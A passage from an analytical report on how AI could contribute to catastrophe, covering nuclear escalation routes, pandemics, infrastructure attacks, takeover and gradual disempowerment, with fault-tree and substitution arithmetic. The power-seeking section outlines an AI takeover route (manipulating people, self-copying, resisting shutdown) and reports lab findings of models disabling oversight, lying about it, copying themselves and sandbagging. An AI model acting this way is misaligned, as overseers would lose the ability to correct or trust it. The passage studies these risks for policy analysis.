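Singer thinks that research of this kind studies a situation that will never arise. He sees nuclear use as a political decision, and expects no leader to hand it to a machine or to "blindly follow" an AI's advice against their own judgement. Only 3% of Americans think that people should trust information from AI almost all the time, so he thinks a president who proposed to trust it with nuclear war would not stay in office long. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned using AI for nuclear decisions.

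This objection is strong against the idea that a president would obey a chatbot, but much weaker against the idea that a president could hold a false belief that began with one. That president would still be following their own judgement, as the officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship presumably were. The officers weren't deferring to AI over their own view of the cargo, because their view came from the intelligence report.

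The Chinese requests have a similar limit as evidence. They suggest that the Chinese military isn't trying to buy an AI nuclear adviser, but a list of nuclear projects would not include an analyst's chatbot or general-use software for sorting satellite pictures. If AI comes to influence nuclear decisions, much of that influence may come through ordinary intelligence tools that nobody classed as nuclear when buying them.

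Singer would accept most of this, since he also expects the danger to come from human decisions, which AI makes worse through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of new weapons. But he is more confident than the evidence allows that AI-written advice will stay far from the leader.

### Fakes in a crisis

AI-generated content from outside a government can also mislead its leader. During a confrontation, a realistic fake video might show a president announcing a strike or soldiers massacring civilians. According to Singer, deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online.

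It would be difficult to start a nuclear war by faking the attack itself. A state that sees a video of a nuclear explosion in one of its own cities can telephone the city, and its satellites and seismic stations would have detected a real explosion. Rethink Priorities therefore asks whether the sources that leaders would rely on for a launch decision are vulnerable to this kind of deception. They probably aren't vulnerable to the simplest fakes.

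Fakes about intentions are more worrying, because no sensor can detect what an enemy is planning. A false recording of a general discussing a first strike might fit what a frightened government already believed. Fakes can also inflame the public. A leader who knows that a massacre video is false may still face millions of people who think it's real and want revenge, and backing down would hurt the leader politically. Keeping a human in charge offers no special protection, since the forger is relying on human fear and anger. More time might help, because experts could expose the fake and the accused government could respond.

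### A faster war with less time to think

Other uses of AI could reduce the time available for decisions. The war with Iran gave some idea of how fast a conventional war can now move. Singer reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in its first four weeks, with AI helping to track and sort them. Keating writes that the Maven targeting system made it possible for the US military to hit 1,000 targets on the first day. One of them was an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The likely cause was outdated data in the system, though questions remain about Maven's part in the bombing.

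Iran has no nuclear weapons, but in a war between nuclear powers, the same pace could lead to a nuclear decision in two ways. Attackers might hit part of the other side's nuclear forces by mistake, since some command posts and missile bases serve both conventional and nuclear units. Or they might win so quickly that the losing government saw nuclear weapons as its only way to stop them. In both cases a human leader would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but the machine speed of the campaign would have determined when the leader faced that decision and left little time for diplomacy.

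New missiles also leave leaders less time for the final decision. Singer points to boost-glide hypersonic weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences. They aren't much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles, but radar detects them later. A leader who once had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and consider a response might have fewer than ten. Singer adds that people under such pressure tend to settle on the first ideas anyone suggests. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, many of the most dangerous American proposals came in the first few days, but President Kennedy's advisers had time to talk themselves out of them.

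Autonomous weapons without nuclear warheads could also be dangerous if two sides' machines reacted to each other faster than their commanders could follow. Guest attributed only 5% of the added risk to this route. Rethink Priorities points out that nuclear powers have fought each other before without using nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons are also most useful where communications are poor, and poor communications would slow the spread of any escalation to the nuclear forces. These are good reasons to doubt that a clash of drones would turn into a nuclear exchange within minutes, but they are less reassuring about a war that humans deliberately fight at high speed for several weeks.

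### When the AI is right about the submarines

The routes so far usually involve a false report, a false alarm, a fake or a rushed decision. Guest worried most about a route that requires no error.

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, because an enemy that expects retaliation has a strong reason not to attack. Submarines and mobile missile launchers provide much of this capability, and they survive mainly because they are hard to find. Rethink Priorities describes how AI might make them easier to find. Autonomous drones could gather far more sensor data over oceans and roads, and image recognition could search it for traces that human analysts wouldn't have time to look for. AI might also help hackers disable the weapons in place.

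AI could help one country locate nearly all of another's missiles. In a crisis, the first country's leaders may be tempted to destroy those missiles before the other side can fire. The weaker country's leaders know this, and may want to launch before they lose their missiles. Each government's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. Humans make every decision in this scenario, and checking the intelligence more carefully won't calm them, because it is accurate.

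Leaders only have to believe the capability exists. False beliefs are a serious problem with AI because outsiders can count ships and warheads but have no good way to measure what an enemy's software can do. Singer recalls that Americans in the 1950s believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Both were myths, and he thinks both contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. A rumoured submarine gap would be at least as hard to disprove.

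There are several reasons for doubt, and Rethink Priorities gives most of them:

- Finding a submarine is not the same as sinking it. An attacker would have to destroy practically every hidden weapon at about the same time, or expect the survivors to fire back.
- The United States could reportedly track Soviet submarines for much of the Cold War, by following them from their bases, and no nuclear strike resulted.
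- Missiles in fixed silos don't rely on hiding in the first place. A country that lost confidence in its submarines could depend more on silos, though it would then have a stronger reason to launch on warning, before an attack destroyed them.
- AI may help defenders as well, for instance by finding the weaknesses in a command system before hackers do.

The first of these seems the most important. A large nuclear power would need extraordinary confidence in its technology to risk its cities on destroying another large arsenal in a single strike. Small arsenals are easier to destroy. Rethink Priorities cites work by Lieber and Press (2017) on whether the United States could find and destroy North Korea's weapons, which would be much easier than disarming Russia. The danger may therefore be greatest where a small nuclear power faces a large one.

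### A measure for each route

These routes work differently, so people propose different measures for them. Some of these measures have already come up as additions to a launch ban.

| Route | What the human still decides | A measure that addresses it | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| False intelligence | Whether to act on a report | Label AI-produced findings and check them against independent sources | Checking takes time, which is what the AI was meant to save |
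| Opaque warning and advice | Whether an attack is real and how to respond | Separate early-warning systems from those that authorise nuclear use, and review both for AI failures | A person who carries the message across may still believe it |
| Synthetic media | Whether to believe and answer a provocation | A crisis line between governments that both sides will pick up | Leaders may distrust a denial, or not answer |
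| Faster conventional war | Whether to use nuclear weapons under pressure | Limits on weapons that shorten warning time, such as hypersonic missiles | States that already have them must agree to give something up |
| Exposed submarines and mobile missiles | Whether to strike before losing the chance | Ocean areas that states agree to keep free of anti-submarine forces | Sensors are easy to hide, and the same ones serve conventional war |

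The measure against false intelligence is the easiest to adopt, and it's largely old advice. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that preventing disaster requires the traditional discipline of checking information against several sources. After the Minab bombing, the software company Palantir changed Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. A second check by the same system helps somewhat, but it doesn't add an independent source. An officer would also need to know which of several agreeing reports came from the same chatbot.

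In a fail-safe review, a nuclear state searches its own weapons, warning and command systems for ways they could lead to nuclear use by accident, mistake or sabotage. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, promotes these reviews and wants them to cover AI. Reviewers could identify every point where an AI system's output enters the chain from sensor to president. They could also feed the system false data to see whether the officers on duty notice, then repeat the test under a deadline, because deadlines mattered so much in Payne's games.

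Unlike a launch ban, which is hard to verify, these reviews are useful even without verification. A state that finds and fixes a fault in its own warning system is safer whatever its rivals do, and it doesn't have to show them anything. Its rivals are safer too, since they would be the target of a mistaken launch. However, outsiders can't tell a thorough review from a superficial one.

What a review catches also depends on which systems it covers. The chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo was not part of any nuclear command system, as far as anyone has reported, so a review of nuclear systems alone would probably have missed it. Reviewers would also have to check the ordinary intelligence offices that supply information in a crisis, where AI is spreading fastest and the rules for checking it are least uniform. Even then, a search for faults would miss the danger from a system that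 works as intended, such as one that reliably finds enemy submarines.

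## Which other routes to catastrophe would a launch ban leave open?

Even if governments closed every nuclear route to catastrophe, AI could still contribute to one by other means. Chin models six kinds of catastrophic AI risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The others include cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI and gradual loss of control.

### An engineered pandemic

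The route to a pandemic begins when a developer builds a model with expert knowledge of biology. Someone who wants to cause mass death gets access to the model, uses its help to make a dangerous pathogen, and releases it. The disease then spreads faster than health authorities can contain it.

The first step may already have happened. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Some people may be attempting the second step. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to change how easily chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades immunity. Such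 a request is hard to judge because either a legitimate scientist or someone planning an attack could have written it.

Researchers disagree about how much AI helps with making the pathogen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people who could use leading language models, without the usual safety filters, finished the core tasks, against five of the 76 who had only the internet. People with AI tended to get further before they failed, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

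The trial offers little reassurance, because so few people succeeded that its main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Models have also improved since. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They think a new trial might find a larger effect. AI helps more when no laboratory is involved. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

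The usual objection is that making a pathogen takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire only by doing laboratory work. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) replies that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, though this claim rests on professional experience and nobody can responsibly test it by experiment. Still, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports an international expert consensus that AI is lowering the expertise such misuse requires. Most novices in the trial failed with or without AI, so inexperience is a real barrier, but it would be unwise to count on it lasting.

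### An attack on infrastructure

Here the chain starts with a model that is good at finding flaws in software. An attacker gets access to the model and uses a flaw it finds to break into the systems that run, say, a power grid. The grid fails, the services that need electricity fail too, and the outage lasts long enough for people to die for lack of water, heating or medical care.

Breaking into computer systems has become much easier. According to Ortutay, Anthropic said in September 2026 that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills, and that one person acting alone could create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier.

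There is much less evidence for the later steps. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives the example of WannaCry, a cyberattack that cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. That harm was serious, but far smaller than millions of deaths. Engineers usually get damaged systems running again, and defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. To cause a catastrophe alone, an attack would probably have to disable many essential systems for weeks or months. A shorter disruption could more plausibly make another disaster worse, for instance by closing hospitals during a pandemic.

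### A system that gathers power

In a third route, which needs no human attacker, a developer builds a highly capable system whose aims conflict with the developer's own. People trust the system and give it access to money, communications and other computers. It gets human help by persuading people, paying them or impersonating someone they know. It then copies itself elsewhere or blocks attempts to shut it down, and people cannot regain control.

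The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for such a loss of control: the system must be capable of it, tend to use its capabilities that way, and work in a setting that gives it the opportunity. Laboratory studies have produced early signs of the first two. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about their actions. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code to a new server. These experiments show what models can do when someone sets up the opportunity, but they provide little evidence of how often a model would do it unprompted.

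In February 2026 the same report judged that AI systems could not yet work alone for long enough to cause a loss of control. In November METR, an independent evaluator, reported that public models could, about half the time, complete tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. A hidden campaign for power would presumably take much longer and would have no clear answer to check, but the gap between what AI systems can do and what such a campaign would require has narrowed since the start of the year.

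Sceptics have other reasons to doubt an AI takeover. Bales notes that the traditional arguments for one depend on a system that is extremely capable and eager enough for power to risk being caught. Developers may avoid building such a system, and people could use other AI tools to resist it. Some experts also expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, but models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, which makes monitoring less reliable. In some experiments, they scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

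### A slow loss of influence

People could also lose control without any system disobeying them. As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more kinds of work, companies and governments hand over first tasks and then decisions. Those that hold back fall behind competitors. Institutions gradually stop needing people's labour and cooperation, so people lose their influence over them and eventually cannot reverse the change.

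*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument for this route. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and fairly content. If it were funded by taxes on AI companies' profits, it would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

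Kulveit and colleagues also argue that institutions already reward some conduct that is bad for people, and that AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do. They add that losses of influence spread from one part of society to another. For example, a company that saves money by replacing its workers can spend some of it on lobbying for laws that let it replace more. Even a remedy can add to the problem. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, it protects their incomes but makes them dependent on a government that no longer needs them. The paper concludes that if the economy, culture and the state drift away from human interests together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps to meet their basic needs.

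Such a society might look prosperous for years, with rapid growth and rising incomes. Each AI system in it could be doing exactly what its owner asked, so even a complete technical solution to disobedient AI would leave this route open.

There is some evidence for the early steps, as people have come to rely more on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the share of American workers using general-purpose AI at 30% in December 2024 and 46% by mid-2025. It also describes a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% after several months of working with it. But there is little sign so far that institutions rely less on people. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, although younger workers in the American jobs most exposed to AI have lost ground.

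Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes the feedback that makes things worse but leaves out the feedback that would slow them down. People who expect to lose their livelihoods and political power tend to organise, strike and vote for someone else, and he finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. This is a good objection to any prediction of steady decline. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that pressure from one system would undermine resistance in another, but they offer little evidence for this beyond their reasoning. Jedlička's alternative is not especially comforting either, since he expects the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to cause major social conflict.

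### Many smaller harms

The first three routes lead to an identifiable disaster or seizure of power. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event decisive if the event would cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. She mainly means a takeover by an AI far more intelligent than people. An accumulative risk builds up as smaller disruptions weaken society, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

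She illustrates accumulative risk with an imagined world in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. A healthier society might have survived the blackout, but in this one markets crash, people who no longer believe official information start rioting, and governments busy with their own crises cannot cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

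One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, because societies mostly recovered. Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that so many interacting harms are impossible to predict, arguing that this is a reason to monitor them. She would have separate bodies watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. For decisive risks, she prefers central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

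Bales reaches a similar conclusion by asking how crises might worsen one another. He makes three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, the harms will be much worse together than separately, and the combination could destroy humanity's long-term potential. His argument depends mostly on the second claim. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens governments. Repeated emergencies use up money and attention. Rich people who can buy protection from the damage have less reason to stop it, and disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong. A society weakened in these ways would handle any further harm badly.

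An AI system would also need less skill to seize power from a divided and exhausted society, particularly if people had already handed it much of that power. The reasons to doubt that an AI could take over today's world are therefore weaker for a world in crisis.

Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong, but acknowledges that harms can sometimes limit each other. For example, a dramatic AI accident might lead to strict regulation that prevents several later ones. Nobody has shown whether harms would more often worsen or limit each other, and the likelihood of a chain of crises depends heavily on the answer.

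### What the routes have in common

These routes end very differently, but their early steps overlap.

| | Engineered pandemic | Infrastructure attack | System that gathers power | Slow loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A highly capable system exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, probably many |
| Someone can reach it | Yes, an attacker | Yes, an attacker | Yes, its developer or a customer | Yes, most organisations |
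| People trust its output | Yes, the attacker follows its advice | Not necessarily, since the attacker can test the result | Yes | Yes |
| Steps specific to the route | Making and releasing a pathogen | Breaking in and causing failures that spread | Recruiting helpers and resisting shutdown | Institutions stop needing people |
| An act that a law could name | Making or releasing the pathogen | Breaking in | Building or releasing a dangerous system | No single act |

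The false report about the Chinese ship also depended on the three shared steps: a chatbot existed, an analyst could use it, and officers believed its output. But "highly capable" covers different abilities. A model with no knowledge of biology could still be excellent at breaking into computers, and the slow loss of influence requires only systems that do ordinary work well and cheaply.

A law can easily name the forbidden act in a pandemic or an infrastructure attack, but the attacker has already decided to break it. For a system that gathers power, the law would have to address the developer, because the system's own acts may look innocent and be legal, such as sending a persuasive email or hiring a contractor. Some proposed "red lines" try to solve this by naming dangerous abilities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* lists unauthorised self-replication, deception and power-seeking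 among them. A regulator could probably recognise unauthorised copying, but would find it much harder to tell when an AI agent negotiating for a company had begun to seek power.

The slow loss of influence involves no single act, like a missile launch, that a government could ban. A bank does nothing wrong by letting AI approve loans, nor does a ministry by using it to draft regulations, but thousands of such choices together cause harm. Kasirzadeh's accumulating disruptions pose the same problem, although some, such as cyberattacks, are crimes in themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, likewise states that conflicts among many interacting AI systems "cannot be corrected through isolated technical fixes". Governments could still require human oversight of critical decisions or tax AI revenues. Kulveit and colleagues support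 such limits but expect them to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because companies and countries have more reason to evade a limit the more money it costs them.

### Are some routes too speculative?

Some experts think AI will never have the abilities a takeover requires. Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as their proponents describe. Chin cites work that supports putting resources into the risks of more limited systems ahead of those of hypothetical superintelligence. Planning for imaginary disasters uses people and money that could go to preventing a pandemic.

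If the sceptics are right, fewer measures are needed, and those measures are more concrete. Governments could set aside the takeover and the slow loss of influence, and concentrate on attackers. They could make it harder for dangerous people to get capable models, fix the software that runs essential services, and prepare for outbreaks. Specific prohibitions would also be more useful, because each remaining route involves an act that can be defined in law.

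The sceptical case is stronger against some of these routes than others, however. Nobody can have direct evidence of a permanent loss of control before it happens, so the lack of such evidence cannot count heavily against it. But that reasoning alone would justify planning for any imaginable catastrophe, so evidence of the early steps matters. For a system that gathers power, researchers have seen several of the necessary behaviours in laboratories, and the argument that AI will never be capable enough has weakened as models have improved. Rapid adoption of AI makes a slow loss of human influence more plausible, but there is no clear sign yet that people are losing control of institutions. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario is more speculative still, since it requires many things to go wrong and few people to respond well.

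Governments can monitor a speculative route before deciding whether to reorganise society to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national income and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Collecting those figures would cost little. If they stayed low as AI improved, the sceptics would have a stronger case. A steep rise would be a reason to consider more expensive measures while people still had the power to adopt them.

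## How much does closing one route lower the total risk?

A launch ban can lower the total risk by no more than the closed route contributes. Fault trees are a standard method engineers use to work out such contributions. According to Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced them in 1962 to analyse the safety of the launch control system for the American Minuteman nuclear missile.

### Fault trees

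A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a harm and works backwards through the events that could cause it. In a fault tree for catastrophic AI risk, the routes to catastrophe would meet at an OR gate, meaning any one of them could cause a catastrophe. The steps of each route would meet at an AND gate, meaning all of them must happen for that route to cause a catastrophe. An engineered pandemic, for instance, requires both a working pathogen and a failure to contain the outbreak.

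A minimal cut set is a set of events that together are enough to cause the harm, but would not be enough if any one of them were missing. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a manual for NASA, give an example in which D happens if A happens together with either B or C. The minimal cut sets are A with B, and A with C. Preventing A rules out D. Preventing B alone doesn't, because A and C can still cause D, so anyone who cannot prevent A has to prevent both B and C.

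One safeguard is enough to rule out a harm only if it prevents at least one event in every minimal cut set. If it misses a set, all the events in that set can still happen, and together they cause the harm. Stamatelatos and colleagues use the term "minimal prevention set" for a smallest group of events whose prevention rules out the harm. Engineers can find these groups from the structure of the tree, without knowing any probabilities.

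The launch ban fails this test. It breaks the cut set for a direct AI launch by removing software's authority to launch, but a false report could still start a war, and an engineered pandemic would still be possible.

Some single measures do better, at least on paper. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, and then causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

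- Such a superintelligence is possible.
- Someone builds the system that starts the process.
- Containment fails.
- People's attempts to give the system safe goals fail.
- The system does not arrive at safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Because these conditions meet at an AND gate, reliably breaking any one of them would prevent this particular catastrophe. But no government can decide whether superintelligence is possible, and the condition that someone builds the first system contains an OR gate, since many different projects might do it, some secretly or in countries that a regulator can't reach. The whole tree also describes only one scenario, which would be one branch among several in a larger tree.

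### Adding up the routes

A measure that leaves some cut sets untouched may still lower the risk a good deal. How much depends on the probabilities.

Let p1, p2 and so on up to pn be the chances that each of n routes leads to catastrophe within some period, such as the next 30 years. The chance that route 1 does not is 1 − p1. If the routes are independent, meaning that whether one occurs has no bearing on the chance of another, then the chance that none of them occurs is the product of all these terms. The total risk is what remains:

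total risk = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn)

Closing route 1 sets p1 to zero, which lowers the total by

p1 × (1 − p2)(1 − p3)...(1 − pn)

Closing the first route lowers the total risk by that route's probability, p1, multiplied by the chance that no other route occurs, because closing it doesn't help if another route would have led to catastrophe anyway. When every chance is small, this correction hardly matters, and the total risk is close to the sum p1 + p2 + ... + pn. Engineers usually use this approximation, adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets.

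The table below applies the formula to five routes. The figures in the second column are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates of real risks. The last column gives the relative risk, which is the risk with a measure in place divided by the risk without it.

| Route | Invented chance | Total risk after closing this route alone | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI launches nuclear weapons directly | 0.1% | 6.83% | 0.99 |
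| AI influences a human decision to launch | 1% | 5.98% | 0.86 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 5.03% | 0.73 |
| Attack on infrastructure | 1% | 5.98% | 0.86 |
| Loss of control | 3% | 4.05% | 0.58 |

With all five routes open, the total risk is about 6.92%. A perfect launch ban lowers it to about 6.83%. Halving the chance of every route lowers it to about 3.51%, a relative risk of 0.51. This lowers the total risk more than completely closing the most dangerous route would.

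This comparison is a little unfair to the ban, because halving five very different risks would be far harder than agreeing on one rule. But with these figures, a broad programme would have to cut the risk from each of the five routes by only about 1.4% to match a ban that worked perfectly, because the route the ban closes contributes so little to the total.

### When the narrow ban wins

The result would reverse if a catastrophic AI launch were much more likely. If several nuclear states had put software in charge of launching, the chance might be 10% instead of 0.1%. With the other four chances unchanged, the total risk would be about 16.1%. The ban would lower it to 6.8%, while halving the chance of catastrophe by every route would lower it only to 8.3%.

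The two options are about equal when the chance of a direct AI launch is 7%, the sum of the other four chances. When the chances are small, closing a route removes nearly all of the risk from that route, while halving the chance of every route removes about half of the total. Closing one route is therefore better when that route accounts for more than half of the total risk. If the broad alternative could only cut every route by a tenth, closing any route that made up more than a tenth of the total would be better.

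The benefit of a narrow prohibition depends on how much of the total risk comes from the act it forbids. A ban on machines starting a nuclear war is not necessarily the most valuable measure, even though such a war would be as terrible as anything in the table.

It would not be surprising if one route accounted for most of the risk. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events in a fault tree contribute significantly to the probability of the harm, and some of these contribute many times more than others. So a narrow measure aimed at one of the largest contributors can be an excellent choice.

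There is little reason to think that direct AI launch is one of them at present. Shanahan, the retired general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. Guest's estimate for Rethink Priorities suggests a larger benefit from the ban than the invented example does. He attributed 30% of the nuclear risk added by AI to delegated launch authority, whereas direct launch makes up about 9% of the nuclear risk in the example. Even 30% is less than half, and it is a share of the nuclear risk alone.

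### Attackers can change their plans

The formula also assumes that closing one route doesn't change the risk from the others. That can be wrong when people choose the route, because someone who finds one blocked may try another. Economists call this substitution. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes how they model terrorism as a game in which a government chooses its defences and the attackers then choose how to respond.

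A safeguard can lose much of its benefit if the attackers it stops switch to another route. In the invented example, closing the pandemic route lowers the total risk from 6.92% to 5.03%. If enough of the blocked attackers turned to infrastructure to raise that route's chance from 1% to 2%, the total would be 5.98%, and about half of the benefit would be lost.

The best-known evidence comes from airports. The United States introduced metal detectors and mandatory passenger screening in early 1973, after a wave of hijackings. In *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (1978), Landes estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976 if the country had not started screening and hijackers had been no more likely to get caught than in 1972. The actual number of hijackings in those years was 11. Landes counted only hijackings, so his estimate could not show whether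 some would-be hijackers had turned to other kinds of attack.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined whether policies that reduced one type of terrorist attack led to more of other types. They took quarterly counts of several types of transnational attack from 1968 to 1988 and tested whether the counts changed when a new policy began. They used vector autoregression, a statistical method in which the count of each type can depend on the recent counts of all the others. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but assassinations, kidnappings and sieges with hostages rose. Fortifying embassies had a similar effect in the long run, with fewer sieges and more assassinations. Enders explained in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that terrorist groups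 economise on scarce resources much as businesses do, and switch to similar attacks when one type starts to require more of those resources.

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, later reviewed the whole field. Among more than 20,000 publications on terrorism, they found only seven that evaluated counter-terrorism measures with at least moderate rigour and met their other criteria. They pooled the findings on airport security and compared the number of attacks per period, usually three months, before and after it began:

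| Type of attack | Average change per period | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | 6.3 fewer | 8.8 fewer to 3.1 fewer |
| Other attacks | 6.8 more | 3.7 more to 9.8 more |
| All findings together | 1.0 fewer | 2.9 fewer to 1.0 more |

This evidence is too weak to prove that metal detectors achieved nothing overall. The last interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with no overall change, a modest fall or a modest rise. The findings came mostly from the same few researchers using overlapping data, and Lum and colleagues warn that their pooled figures are only illustrative. Counting attacks also gives the kidnapping of one person the same weight as the hijacking of a full airliner. CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings at Airports*, a US Justice Department summary of the same evidence, rates the practice "Promising" for reducing hijackings. It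 adds that four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so the results may not apply to airport security today.

Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, examined 1,101 attempted hijackings from 1931 to 2003, with the fullest information on 828 that took place before 1986. They too found that metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new attempts less likely. But when they separated the hijackers by motive, they found that the policies they studied had significantly reduced only the hijackings by people who were not terrorists.

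Many hijackers of that time wanted a flight to Cuba or a ransom, and it's hard to imagine them turning to assassination instead. If terrorists kept hijacking planes about as often as before, something else may have caused the rise in their other attacks. The two results could both be true, since the data and definitions differ, and the method might have missed a small but real fall in terrorist hijackings. Still, together they give less support than either would alone to the idea that terrorists switched from one method to another.

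A safeguard that stops an attack from succeeding may also prevent several later attacks of the same kind, which is the opposite effect to substitution. Dugan and colleagues found that hijackings became more frequent after several successful ones close together, apparently because success encouraged imitators. They cite an earlier estimate that each successful hijacking for extortion in the United States led to two further attempts on average.

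Attackers may also keep to their original plan if they care enough about the target. Enders and Sandler (2005), in *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, make this point themselves. Using about 12,500 incidents from 1968 to 2003, they looked for a shift in attacks from rich countries to poor ones after 11 September 2001, when rich countries greatly increased their security. They found no clear general shift. They did find that attacks, especially those on American targets, had moved from Europe and Africa to the Middle East and Asia, and they concluded that homeland security had made the United States safer but not necessarily its citizens.

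Whether attackers switch to another method seems to depend on whether it would serve the same purpose and be within their means. A group that wants mass death might well attack the power grid instead of releasing a pathogen if AI companies stopped their models from helping with biology. A criminal who breaks into hospital computers for ransom would have no reason to switch to pathogens. AI could make switching easier because one general-purpose model may be able to help with several kinds of attack, so an attacker would no longer need to recruit a different expert for each.

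### Accidents do not

Fixing a faulty sensor doesn't make other sensors more likely to fail, and preventing a hallucinated warning from firing a missile doesn't make it more likely to trigger an attack on a power station. A safeguard against accidents should therefore keep its full benefit, while a safeguard against attackers may lose some of its benefit because attackers can deliberately switch to another route.

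This favours the launch ban, because much of the danger it removes is accidental, such as software with launch authority misreading its data. In the invented example, the ban lowers the total risk by only 0.09 percentage points, but accidents would not offset any of that reduction.

Some of the danger is deliberate, however. An enemy who had planned to hack an automated launcher might hack the warning system instead. An AI system that pursued its own aims would also behave more like an attacker than a faulty sensor. If it could not launch weapons, it might try to deceive the people who can.

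Governments may adapt too, because the ban doesn't remove their reasons for wanting automation. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike could give launch authority to more officers in the field, or build a simple automatic trigger that falls outside the ban's definition of AI. It could also use more AI in early warning, so that a human leader could decide faster. In the invented example, if such changes raised the chance of an AI-influenced human launch from 1% to only 1.1%, the total risk would return to about what it was before the ban.

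Nobody has shown that states would respond in this way, and they might do the reverse. If a launch ban led to talks on AI in early warning, as some of its supporters hope, it could also lower the chance of an AI-influenced launch. A reduction of that size would roughly double the ban's value. When a measure closes a very small route, its side effects on larger routes can easily matter more than its direct effect.

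### How far to trust the arithmetic

The assumption that routes are independent is convenient but probably false. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write that most current models of AI risk treat their quantities as independent and that this is "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software evade detection. Accounting for such connections is laborious because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from ten among five quantities to 45 among ten.

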